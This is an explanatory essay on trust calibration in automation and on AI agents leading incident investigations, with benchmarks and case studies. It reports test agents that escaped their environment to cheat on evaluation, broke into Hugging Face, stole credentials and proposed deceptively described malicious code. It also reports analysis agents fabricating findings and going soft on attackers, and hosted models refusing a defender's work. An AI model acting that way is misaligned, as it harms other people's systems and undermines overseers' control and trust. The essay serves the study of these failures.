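# Trust in AI after failures: why operators give AI the lead in investigations, and how its errors compare with human errors

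## What does it mean to trust a machine with a decision?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together. It concerns people who depend on a machine for part of their job and must judge how much to let it do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms AI researchers still use, defines automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An autopilot fits that definition, as does an AI system that reads the records of a computer failure and proposes a cause. The operator is the person or team that runs the system, decides what to delegate to automation and answers for the result. Operators now delegate such investigations to AI even though they know it makes mistakes. Whether this is wise depends on how often the AI errs and on what operators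 do with its output.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See begin with cases like these because a better machine would have prevented only the first problem.

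### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator who could check every output without spending time or effort, or who had nothing to lose from a wrong one, would not need to trust the machine.

Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being exposed after taking one. Lee and See separate these meanings using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or letting it act.

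Operators' trust in a tool often doesn't match their use of it. An operator may trust a tool but not use it, because there is no time to start it or because starting it takes more effort than it saves. Another may have little trust in a tool but accept its answer anyway at the end of a long shift, with forty alerts waiting. A researcher who counted only acceptances would wrongly conclude that the second operator trusted the tool more than the first.

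With a simple device, an operator can rely on understanding instead of trust. Lee and See argue that with complex automation, complete understanding becomes impractical, and so does watching every step, so trust guides the choices that the operator's knowledge cannot settle. Trust can rest on three kinds of information, which they call performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these can be volatile. This matters for AI because an operator who cannot follow how a system reached its answer has mostly its past performance to go on.

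### Calibration, resolution and specificity

An operator needs trust that fits the system, and more trust is not necessarily a better fit. Lee and See describe this fit with three measures.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is called distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time on one kind of problem and 55 per cent on another, and that the two kinds are equally common. An operator who estimates its accuracy at 80 and 75 per cent is close to the truth on average (77.5 against 75). But her estimates differ by only five points when the AI's actual accuracy differs by forty, so she will treat its answers to both kinds of problem in much the same way, even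 though it is wrong nearly half the time on the second.

Specificity is whether an operator trusts the right part of the system at the right time. If an AI is good at finding relevant records but poor at explaining causes, an operator with high functional specificity trusts its searches and doubts its explanations, while one with low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole system. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change. If a server stops saving records for an hour, any analysis of that hour deserves less trust, even if the system worked well the day before.

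### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures of reliance their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, in which people fail to monitor the automation or let it bias their decisions. The term doesn't imply bad intent, as it does when people now talk about criminals "misusing" AI. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped.

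Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which they attribute to designers ignoring how rare the alarming condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds on 1 per cent of the healthy checks. In 1,000 checks, it will give one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore its alarms therefore has a real reason to, even though the detector is right 99 per cent of the time.

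They add a third term, abuse, for when designers automate functions and managers install them without regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so when an operator relies on a machine too much or too little, the cause may be a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, show how to measure misuse and disuse separately. In one experiment, participants looked at about 200 pictures of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before they answered, a program gave its own verdict, which was correct 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers took misuse to be the participants' error rate on pictures where the program was wrong,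 and disuse to be their error rate where it was right. The values were 0.27 and 0.13, and misuse was the larger however reliable the program was. (The rates come from a signal-detection measure, so they are not simple percentages of pictures.)

In companion experiments, participants answered first, then saw the program's verdict, and finally chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the program had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the difference to automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid instead of checking, which can operate only if the advice comes first. Timing may not be the whole explanation, because participants were asked for a verdict on each picture in one case and a single choice at the end in the other. Still, similar people doing a similar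 task favoured the program or themselves depending on the arrangement, so it would be a mistake to sort operators into the credulous and the stubborn.

### From assistant to lead

"Relying on AI" can mean very different things, depending on which part of the work the AI does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can be automated fully, partly or not at all, independently of the others.

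An investigation passes through all four. Suppose an online payment service stopped working for forty minutes, and its operator wants to find the root cause, meaning the condition whose removal would have prevented the failure. The evidence is mostly logs, the time-stamped records that computers keep of their own activity.

| Stage | In the investigation | AI as assistant | AI in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
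| Gathering | Collecting logs, alerts and recent changes | Fetches what the operator requests | Selects what to fetch |
| Analysing | Ordering events, forming and testing hypotheses | Summarises; the operator forms the hypotheses | Forms the hypotheses and tests them |
| Choosing | Settling on the root cause and the repair | The operator decides | Proposes a conclusion; the operator approves or rejects it |
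| Acting | Undoing a change, replacing a part | The operator acts | The operator acts, or the AI does after approval |

The last row does little to distinguish an assistant from a lead, because an AI with no permission to alter anything can still lead an investigation if it selects what to examine, forms the hypotheses and proposes the conclusion. The stages also repeat, since each hypothesis determines which records to collect next. An operator who approves the result is therefore judging a case built from evidence that the AI selected. If the AI never opened a second server's logs, its report may look complete without them. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Here, the operator moves from finding an answer to judging one, often with less first-hand knowledge of the evidence than before.

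### One hundred findings

Suppose an AI has led a series of investigations and produced 100 findings, 90 of them correct. Operator A accepts all 100. Operator B has heard that the system is 90 per cent accurate and accepts 90, but the ten that B rejects are all correct, so B still accepts all ten wrong findings.

A and B can each claim to have matched the system's average accuracy. A can argue that each finding is far more likely to be right than wrong, so accepting it is always the better bet. B's acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, but B handled only 80 findings correctly, compared with A's 90. Dzindolet and colleagues distinguish misuse from disuse. Expressed as simple proportions, both A and B have a misuse rate of 10 out of 10 because they accepted every wrong finding, and B also has a disuse rate of 10 out of 90 because B rejected 10 of the correct ones.

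B was a little unlucky, but the policy is poor in any case. Let *a* be the share of findings that are right and *q* the share that an operator accepts, and suppose the operator cannot tell good findings from bad. The expected share handled correctly is then

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

If a system's findings are right 90 per cent of the time, an operator who accepts all of them decides correctly 90 per cent of the time, while one who accepts a random 90 per cent of them decides correctly only 82 per cent of the time. Matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy therefore lowers the operator's accuracy unless the rejected findings are mostly wrong.

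This treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, but in an investigation they seldom are. Rejecting a correct finding usually means repeating some work, while accepting a wrong one can mean repairing a healthy part and leaving the fault in place. At 90 per cent accuracy, accepting everything is better than rejecting everything only if a wrong acceptance does less than nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Beyond that ratio, A's policy fails too, even though the system's accuracy hasn't changed.

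Operator C does better by knowing where most of the errors are. Suppose 20 of the findings concern the order of events on machines whose clocks disagree, and eight of the ten errors are among them. The AI is then right on 12 of those 20 (60 per cent) and on 78 of the other 80 (97.5 per cent). C accepts the 80 and checks the 20 against the original logs. If the checks are sound, C will find all eight errors.

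| Operator | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 98 |

C still accepts two wrong findings, but reliance can be good without being perfect. It is good when the operator tends to accept correct findings and reject wrong ones, with no more checking than the operator can manage. Checking twenty findings at random would have exposed two errors on average, so C's advantage comes from resolution and functional specificity, not from extra effort.

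Using a system may not be enough to give C this knowledge. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom, not recruited for medical expertise, to judge 15 outputs of an AI that assesses skin lesions for melanoma. They then compared the participants' ratings with the AI's actual performance on those cases. The ratings did not become steadily more accurate over the 15 cases, and participants found it hard to separate their trust in the AI from their estimate of its accuracy. But the researchers did not tell participants the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. An operator who never finds out which of an AI's findings were wrong has the same problem.

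### Why an agent's errors are hard to list

C also needed to know that clock disagreements were a failure mode, a specific and recurring way the system goes wrong. For older automation, engineers can list most of the failure modes before anyone uses the device. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Little can go wrong beyond a sensor misreading, a switch sticking or someone choosing the wrong setting. An autopilot is far more complicated, and crews get confused by it, but its designers specified its modes, the signals it receives and the controls it can move.

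The AI in a modern investigation is typically an analysis agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that uses tools to search and read records, working by itself through many steps. It can take in any record its tools can reach and produce any statement in ordinary language. It may misread a time stamp, skip a file, mistake a coincidence for a cause, or report a check that it never ran. An early error also affects what it examines later. An agent with only four options at each of 20 steps has about a trillion possible paths, and nobody can test more than a small fraction of them.

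Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a deeper problem with the idea of calibrating trust. To compare trust with trustworthiness, someone must be able to tell which outputs were correct, and the goals and alternatives must stay fixed during the comparison. Decision theorists call problems that meet these conditions "small worlds". In a "large world", people cannot know all the possible states and consequences in advance. Benk and Sokol argue that a sharper mathematical definition of good reliance would not help, because such definitions assume known values and a known best answer, so they work only once someone has settled the problem.

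Their argument is conceptual, with a hiker at a fork in the path as its example, and they do not discuss agents that investigate failures. Investigations seem to lie between the two worlds. At the outset nobody can list every possible cause, and the right answer may be one that neither the operator nor the AI has thought of. Afterwards, operators can often test a finding by removing the supposed cause, recreating the conditions, and seeing whether the system fails again. Where they can run that test, they can count an agent's errors and sort them by kind, as C did. Where they cannot, because the failure was a single event or the evidence is gone, they will count a wrong finding as correct if everyone accepted it.

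## Why do operators give AI the lead in an investigation?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had to investigate a break-in without knowing who was behind it. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. They had escaped from their test environment to look for information that would help them cheat in the test, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. They got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's machines run hidden code, then spent a weekend collecting credentials and moving between groups of servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

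Hugging Face investigated the attack largely with AI. A language model was already screening its security alerts, and this screening flagged the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used analysis agents to examine the full log of the attacker's actions, which had more than 17,000 entries. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

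The alerting worked less well than the analysis. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the alerts did not rise in priority as they should have, so they never formed a single picture during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which run on their makers' computers, but these blocked its requests because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs described the same problem in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, and said he still used an older model because of it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company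 Z.ai. Anyone can download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Running it in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

These were good reasons to choose GLM-5.2, but they concern availability and control of data, not whether the model reconstructs attacks correctly. Hugging Face does not say in its disclosure how many mistakes the agents made. It advises other defenders to have a model "vetted and ready before an incident", which suggests that it had not vetted this one. CAISI, a US government centre that assesses AI models, has tested GLM-5.2 for hacking skill and for resistance to hijacking, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of an agent. It judged the model probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, though less so than closed American ones. This matters for an agent that will read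 an attacker's files, but a model that resists hijacking can still reconstruct the attack incorrectly.

People could check some of the AI's work. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the encrypted material that the attacking agents had sent, and the investigators compared the actions with Hugging Face's own logs. A badly deciphered command will usually be gibberish, so a person can spot the failure. But if an agent wrongly dismisses a real intrusion as a decoy, the answer won't look wrong. An operator needs a track record for judgements like that, and Hugging Face had no time to build one.

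### AI in routine outages

Break-ins on this scale are rare, but online services fail every day, and software companies now use AI agents to find out why. At large companies, site reliability engineers usually do this work, taking turns on call to answer alarms at any hour.

In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google divides this work between people and machines. At the lowest of its five levels of autonomy, automation only monitors the systems. At the next level it also investigates, while people still choose and carry out the repair, so investigation is the first job after monitoring that Google's engineers hand over. The company's agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to alarms. It tests hypotheses about the cause and selects a repair. An engineer must approve the repair in critical operations, but in minor incidents the agent acts alone. If it can't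 find the cause, it passes the case to an engineer with a record of what it tried.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for the systems that build and test its code. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra recalls that a colleague reported at ten one night that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude, the company's AI model, traced the problem to a setting changed that morning and advised that the change was safe to reverse. The colleague reversed it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the fix had worked. Other companies give AI a smaller or larger part. Atlassian's system produces a ranked list of hypotheses, according to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026). NeuBird, which sells AI agents for this work, has its AI run the whole response and call people in when it needs their judgement, as Stevens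 (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*.

Alex Palcuie, one of the Anthropic engineers who keep Claude running, gave a more sceptical account in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference. People often ask him whether Claude now fixes its own outages, and he said it does not. If it could, he said, his team might not need to hire so many people. Yet since January he had been turning to Claude before his monitoring dashboards.

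Palcuie explained this by dividing an investigation into observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding and acting. He called Claude superhuman at observing. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to look into a rise in server errors. It found a bug that appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images, then noticed that about 200 accounts had begun sending such requests that night. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had been creating at nine a minute. Claude concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors and reported a bug.

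Claude was much worse at interpreting what it observed. Its servers keep intermediate results in a store called a cache, so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for each new word. When the cache fails, the servers must repeat a lot of work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time this happened, Claude concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in its instructions could fix this mistake, but he expected it to keep confusing correlation with causation elsewhere. He also warned that a new engineer would immediately believe Claude's explanation.

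These are one engineer's examples, without a count of how often Claude was right. Palcuie spoke in March 2026, and newer models may do better. But an Anthropic employee has little reason to exaggerate Claude's failures, and his account explains how an operator can rely heavily on an AI in one stage of an investigation and distrust it in the next.

### Speed claims and accuracy

Companies that use or sell these agents publish more about their speed than about their accuracy. In an article that also promotes the product, Anthropic says that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that in the fastest cases it names the root cause within four minutes. Anthropic concedes that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time" but does not say how often Claude is wrong.

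Google has better evidence from a controlled comparison, in which giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis cut the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also credit a set of AI-assisted dashboards with a cut of about 44 per cent, but they describe no controlled comparison for that figure, and it covers only the incidents the dashboards support, which may be easier. Even the 10 per cent result doesn't measure how often the hypotheses were right, because a few very good leads could shorten the average while many others were useless.

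Tests by outsiders have been less favorable. Palacin and Brown (2025), in *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, gave AI models the records of a demonstration online shop with known faults. On a simple payment fault, two of four models found the cause at once and the other two needed a hint. On a harder fault, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the failing service but missed the cause until the testers asked follow-up questions. Palacin and Brown concluded that AI was not ready to find root causes by itself. The models they tested are now old, and they deliberately gave them basic instructions. They also work for ClickHouse, which benefits from this conclusion because its database helps engineers search such records.

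*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases from two simulated services. The best accuracy was 78 per cent on one service and 68 per cent on the other. In about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence an operator would need to confirm it.

Accuracy figures also depend on how answers are marked. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), users could not upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. One model's diagnosis was a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". It still scored well because the automatic marking rewarded words it shared with the correct answer. A vendor's accuracy figure means little unless the vendor explains what counted as correct.

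### Volume and speed

The amount of evidence is a strong reason to use AI. At one minute for each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, one person would have needed about 37 eight-hour days to review them all, and five people would have needed more than a week.

Reading only a sample of the log works badly when few of the events are important. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the attacker's actions failed. If only 20 of the 17,600 actions had given the attacker lasting access, a random tenth of the log would have contained two of them on average, and the company would have left the other 18 routes open.

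People therefore need a machine to read the log because of its volume, but that doesn't mean the machine will understand what it reads. Palcuie found AI best at gathering evidence, and his experience supports giving it that job. It gives much less support for accepting the AI's explanation of the evidence. In practice, operators find it hard to hand over only the gathering, because an agent that has just read everything will usually offer a cause as well.

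Speed can justify relying on an AI that is often wrong. Suppose an AI takes *t* minutes to name a cause and is right with probability *a*, while an engineer takes *T* minutes and is always right. If the AI is wrong, the team loses *w* minutes on a useless repair before the engineer starts work. Asking the AI first then takes an average of

*t* + (1 − *a*)(*w* + *T*)

minutes to reach the right cause. This is less than *T* whenever *a* is greater than (*t* + *w*)/(*T* + *w*). If the AI takes 5 minutes, the engineer takes 60 and a wrong repair wastes 20, the AI needs to be right only 31 per cent of the time to save time on average.

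An operator can therefore know that an AI makes many mistakes and still be right to let it investigate first. Palcuie's advice fits this reasoning. When Claude suggests that a recent change caused an outage, and the change is easy to undo, he recommends testing this by undoing the change and seeing whether the errors fall.

The advantage shrinks if mistakes waste more time. If a wrong repair wastes three hours, the AI must be right 77 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the team recognises a wrong answer and that the answer doesn't mislead the engineer who takes over. Palcuie's warning about new engineers casts doubt on the second assumption, and the first may not hold at all after a break-in. If an agent overlooks a stolen credential, no change in a graph will reveal the mistake. Hugging Face urgently needed to work fast, but it could not count on finding errors as an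 engineer can when undoing a change.

### Staff and cost

Vendors often say there are too few engineers to do the work by hand. Venkat Ramakrishnan, NeuBird's president, told Stevens that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up, and that platform teams had stayed the same size or shrunk while their systems grew. "You cannot hire at scale," he said. He has a product to sell, but companies that build agents for their own use describe a similar pressure. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Google is preparing for a fourfold increase in the pace of development.

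Much of that extra code comes from AI. A company that lets AI write more of its software has more changes to test and more possible causes to consider when something breaks, while the number of people who know the software well may not grow. Relying on AI to write code therefore creates much of the need to rely on AI to investigate failures. That need is real, but it doesn't depend on how well the AI investigates.

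Relying on AI may also worsen the shortage that led operators to it. Palcuie worries that junior engineers will no longer learn from easy incidents and will be unprepared for a failure the model cannot resolve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the volume of work, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents operate. Yet Google's own agent passes a case to a person when it cannot find the cause, so Google's plan still depends on a skill that it expects engineers to use less and less. If the agent handles all the easy cases, engineers will have little practice when they receive the hardest ones.

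Cost is another reason to give AI the lead, besides the shortage of staff. On the payment fault, Palacin and Brown's models finished in two or three minutes and cost between $0.10 and $3.15, less than an engineer is paid for a few minutes' work. These figures exclude the time people spent guiding the models and checking their answers. Cost also influenced Hugging Face's choice between models. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the hosted models had been slower, more expensive and prone to refuse, Mint reports.

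The low price of an AI investigation also means that the AI can take the lead without anyone deciding that it should, because it starts first. If an agent can start at once for a dollar while an engineer still has to get to a computer, it makes sense to run the agent on every alarm. Google's system spends about two minutes collecting context before an alert reaches a person. Palcuie recommends sending the alert to an agent straight away, so that an engineer who arrives five or ten minutes later can start from what it has found. By then the agent has chosen what to examine and often identified a suspected cause. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people tended to follow a program when they saw its answer before forming their own.

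### Impartiality and pressure to justify

An operator might also prefer an AI because it has no job or reputation to protect. Ramakrishnan complains that engineers who join a conference call during an outage are "trying to prove their innocence" instead of looking for the cause. This is plausible, since a database team investigating an outage may find reasons to blame the network, and the network team may find reasons to blame the database.

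An AI without a personal stake can still favour some explanations over others. Claude, for example, blamed a shortage of servers every time the cache failed. Operators can also build in a preference. Anthropic's on-call agent begins each investigation by reading a file of lessons from past incidents, so its first hypothesis starts from what has gone wrong recently. That will often save time, but it could mislead the agent when a new fault resembles an old one. An AI's maker may also have an interest in the result, as Anthropic may when Claude, which it makes, investigates its own failures.

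Even if operators know all this, they may find an AI's conclusion easier to defend than their own. The historian Theodore Porter studied an older version of this problem in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials often replace their own judgement with numerical rules because outsiders distrust them. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded by making its cost-benefit calculations more detailed and more uniform. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, also made calculations but kept more discretion.

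Porter argues that following a rule protects an official. An engineer who says "I judged this dam worth building" can be accused of favouritism, while one who says "the benefits exceed the costs by the standard method" can point to a procedure that anyone could repeat. The procedure protects the engineer even if it is no more accurate than the engineer's own judgement. If AI offers the same protection, a manager under criticism may prefer to say "the system identified the cause" rather than "my best engineer thinks so", even when the engineer is more often right.

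Porter wrote long before language models, and the comparison is imperfect. A fixed formula gives the same answer to everyone who enters the same figures, but an analysis agent run twice on the same records may follow a different path and identify a different cause. It therefore lacks the repeatability that made rules useful to the Corps, although people who don't know this may still find it impersonal and therefore fair.

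These cases offer little evidence that companies adopted AI because they were under pressure to justify their decisions. Google and Anthropic have strong engineering teams that were not defending themselves against outsiders, and both companies say they chose AI because of the volume of work. Companies that needed to convince outsiders turned to people outside the company. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists during its investigation. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and worked with the research groups METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of its agents' behaviour.

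Porter's argument may apply better where regulators demand explanations. New York's regulators began auditing AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Such an audit could make a utility more cautious about AI, but it could also lead the utility to prefer systems that record every step, because those records are easy to show to an auditor. Google already requires its agents to log the evidence they used and the hypotheses they considered. People can use such a log to check an investigation, but having the log doesn't mean anyone has checked it.

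### Need and evidence of reliability

An operator can have good reasons to use an AI whose accuracy nobody has measured. Hugging Face had to remove an intruder and had a log too long to read by hand, and working more slowly would have carried its own risks. But volume, urgency, short staffing, low cost and the wish for an easily defended answer only make the AI's answer more valuable, without making it more likely to be right. Impartiality would be evidence of reliability if AI had it, but Claude's repeated mistake about the cache shows that an investigator with no stake in the outcome can still be biased.

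Evidence of reliability has to come from results on similar work. Google says it requires such evidence before it lets an agent act with less supervision. Its engineers compare the agent's repairs with those in a set of past incidents that human experts have verified. The agent must specify exactly what to change, including the program and version where relevant, so a vague suggestion to undo a recent change does not count as correct. It must also succeed consistently on a given kind of incident before it can handle that kind alone.

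This is a much better basis for delegation than need, though it has weaknesses. To collect verified examples, Google's system waits until an incident ends and then suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion without checking it, and the mistake then becomes part of the standard for judging the AI. Another weakness is that the final score measures whether the agent chose the right repair, which is easier than explaining the failure. Restarting a server can end an outage without revealing why it happened. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they do not publish how often it found the right cause.

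## How reliable is an AI that leads an investigation?

Operators rarely publish the mistakes their AI investigators make. METR and Redwood Research did so in August 2026, after assessing the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had far too much evidence to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI, and their report describes what the AI got wrong. A single case can't show how often such mistakes happen, so researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with known answers.

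### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions in a run that could last days. They also received the contents of an unauthorised message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels, which would take three people about nine years to read at a novel a day each.

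The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. An agent often managed a tree of sub-agents, which read parts of the material and reported back. To find out how common a behaviour was, the investigators had the model search every transcript for relevant moments and rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. They did this twelve times. OpenAI provided free computing worth roughly $400,000, and by the third visit it let the investigators process 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

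People chose the questions, but the AI selected most of the passages they saw and wrote the first interpretation of them. Its reports came to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check the reports against the transcripts, but short extracts made little sense without the many pages around them. They concede that they had to defer substantially to the AI.

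### Errors in the analysis

One analysis agent drew a draft chart that left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. A third, told to look for anything interesting, returned some real examples of agents in conflict, but also many claims that did not hold up when the investigators examined them.

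Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the attackers were planning their work.

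The second opinion made the account worse, which is a reason for caution if an operator plans to check one agent with another. A summary that is slightly too favorable is harder to catch than missing data in a chart, which somebody could discover by counting, because the summary may contain no false statement. A reader who sees a hundred such summaries will form a mistaken impression without finding any error to correct. Wijk and colleagues warn that their own anecdotes may have this problem, making the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was or their teamwork more impressive.

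Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis, and he half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", after the slang word for careless AI output. He wrote on X that the analysis agents' work was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that a single agent can take in only a tiny fraction of so much text, so it depends on sub-agents, and it may be bad at getting useful work out of them. The agent that writes the overall conclusion is then working from summaries, much like the person who reads it. If each level of summary keeps an important detail nine times in ten, the detail survives three levels only 73 per cent of the time.

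Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports with better-judged confidence. Nobody did the same work by hand to test this, but the investigators had watched the agents closely and had used them for similar analysis before. They also say that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. Better instructions improved the agents' work somewhat, but the investigators remained less sure of their conclusions than they would be about an incident small enough to study by hand.

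### What people could check

The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, as well as parts of many transcripts, usually parts that an analysis agent had picked out. Reading those parts can show whether the agent described them correctly, but not what it left out.

This matters most when the AI reports that something hardly ever happened. One sweep for agents that had considered telling a human about the attack returned ten examples from the whole collection, of which between three and six were real. Ten examples are easy to check, but to confirm that there were no others, someone would have to read transcripts in which the AI had found nothing. If 13 agents, or one in a hundred, had considered it, a person who read 20 transcripts at random would still have an 82 per cent chance of finding none of them. The investigators did read some passages chosen at random, but passages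 are an even smaller sample than whole transcripts.

The investigators could test other work much more thoroughly. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so an analysis agent wrote a program to estimate the times. The program found moments when an attacking agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times of the actions in between. The investigators hid known times one by one and compared them with the program's estimates. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours, and the test favoured stretches with many clock readings. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were close. An operator could rely on this program with some confidence, even though an unreliable agent wrote it, because the investigators could check its estimates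 against known times.

The investigators had no such answers for the agents' motives. Analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and classed 97 of them as wanting access to the program that would score their test, or information about it. The investigators published this figure with a warning that they had not had time to check the classifications in detail. They also had little time to read the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. With AI, the three investigators did not have to read all the evidence themselves, but the AI produced more analysis than they could read.

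### Most of the evidence was missing

The largest gap in the investigation came from which transcripts the agents had, not from how well they read them. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not know how much of the activity these covered. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found authors for only three of those.

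OpenAI then searched more carefully and found six of the fifteen authors, so the analysis agent had missed half of those it could have found. The numbers are small, so the true rate could be quite different. OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages. The two groups concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators repeated their check with a new sample of 100 messages. This time the analysis agent found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and a likely author for six more. If only 95 per cent of all the messages had come from agents in the new collection, a result this good would occur less than 4 per cent of the time. If the agent's matches were right, the collection now included almost all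 the authors, although many transcripts still had short gaps.

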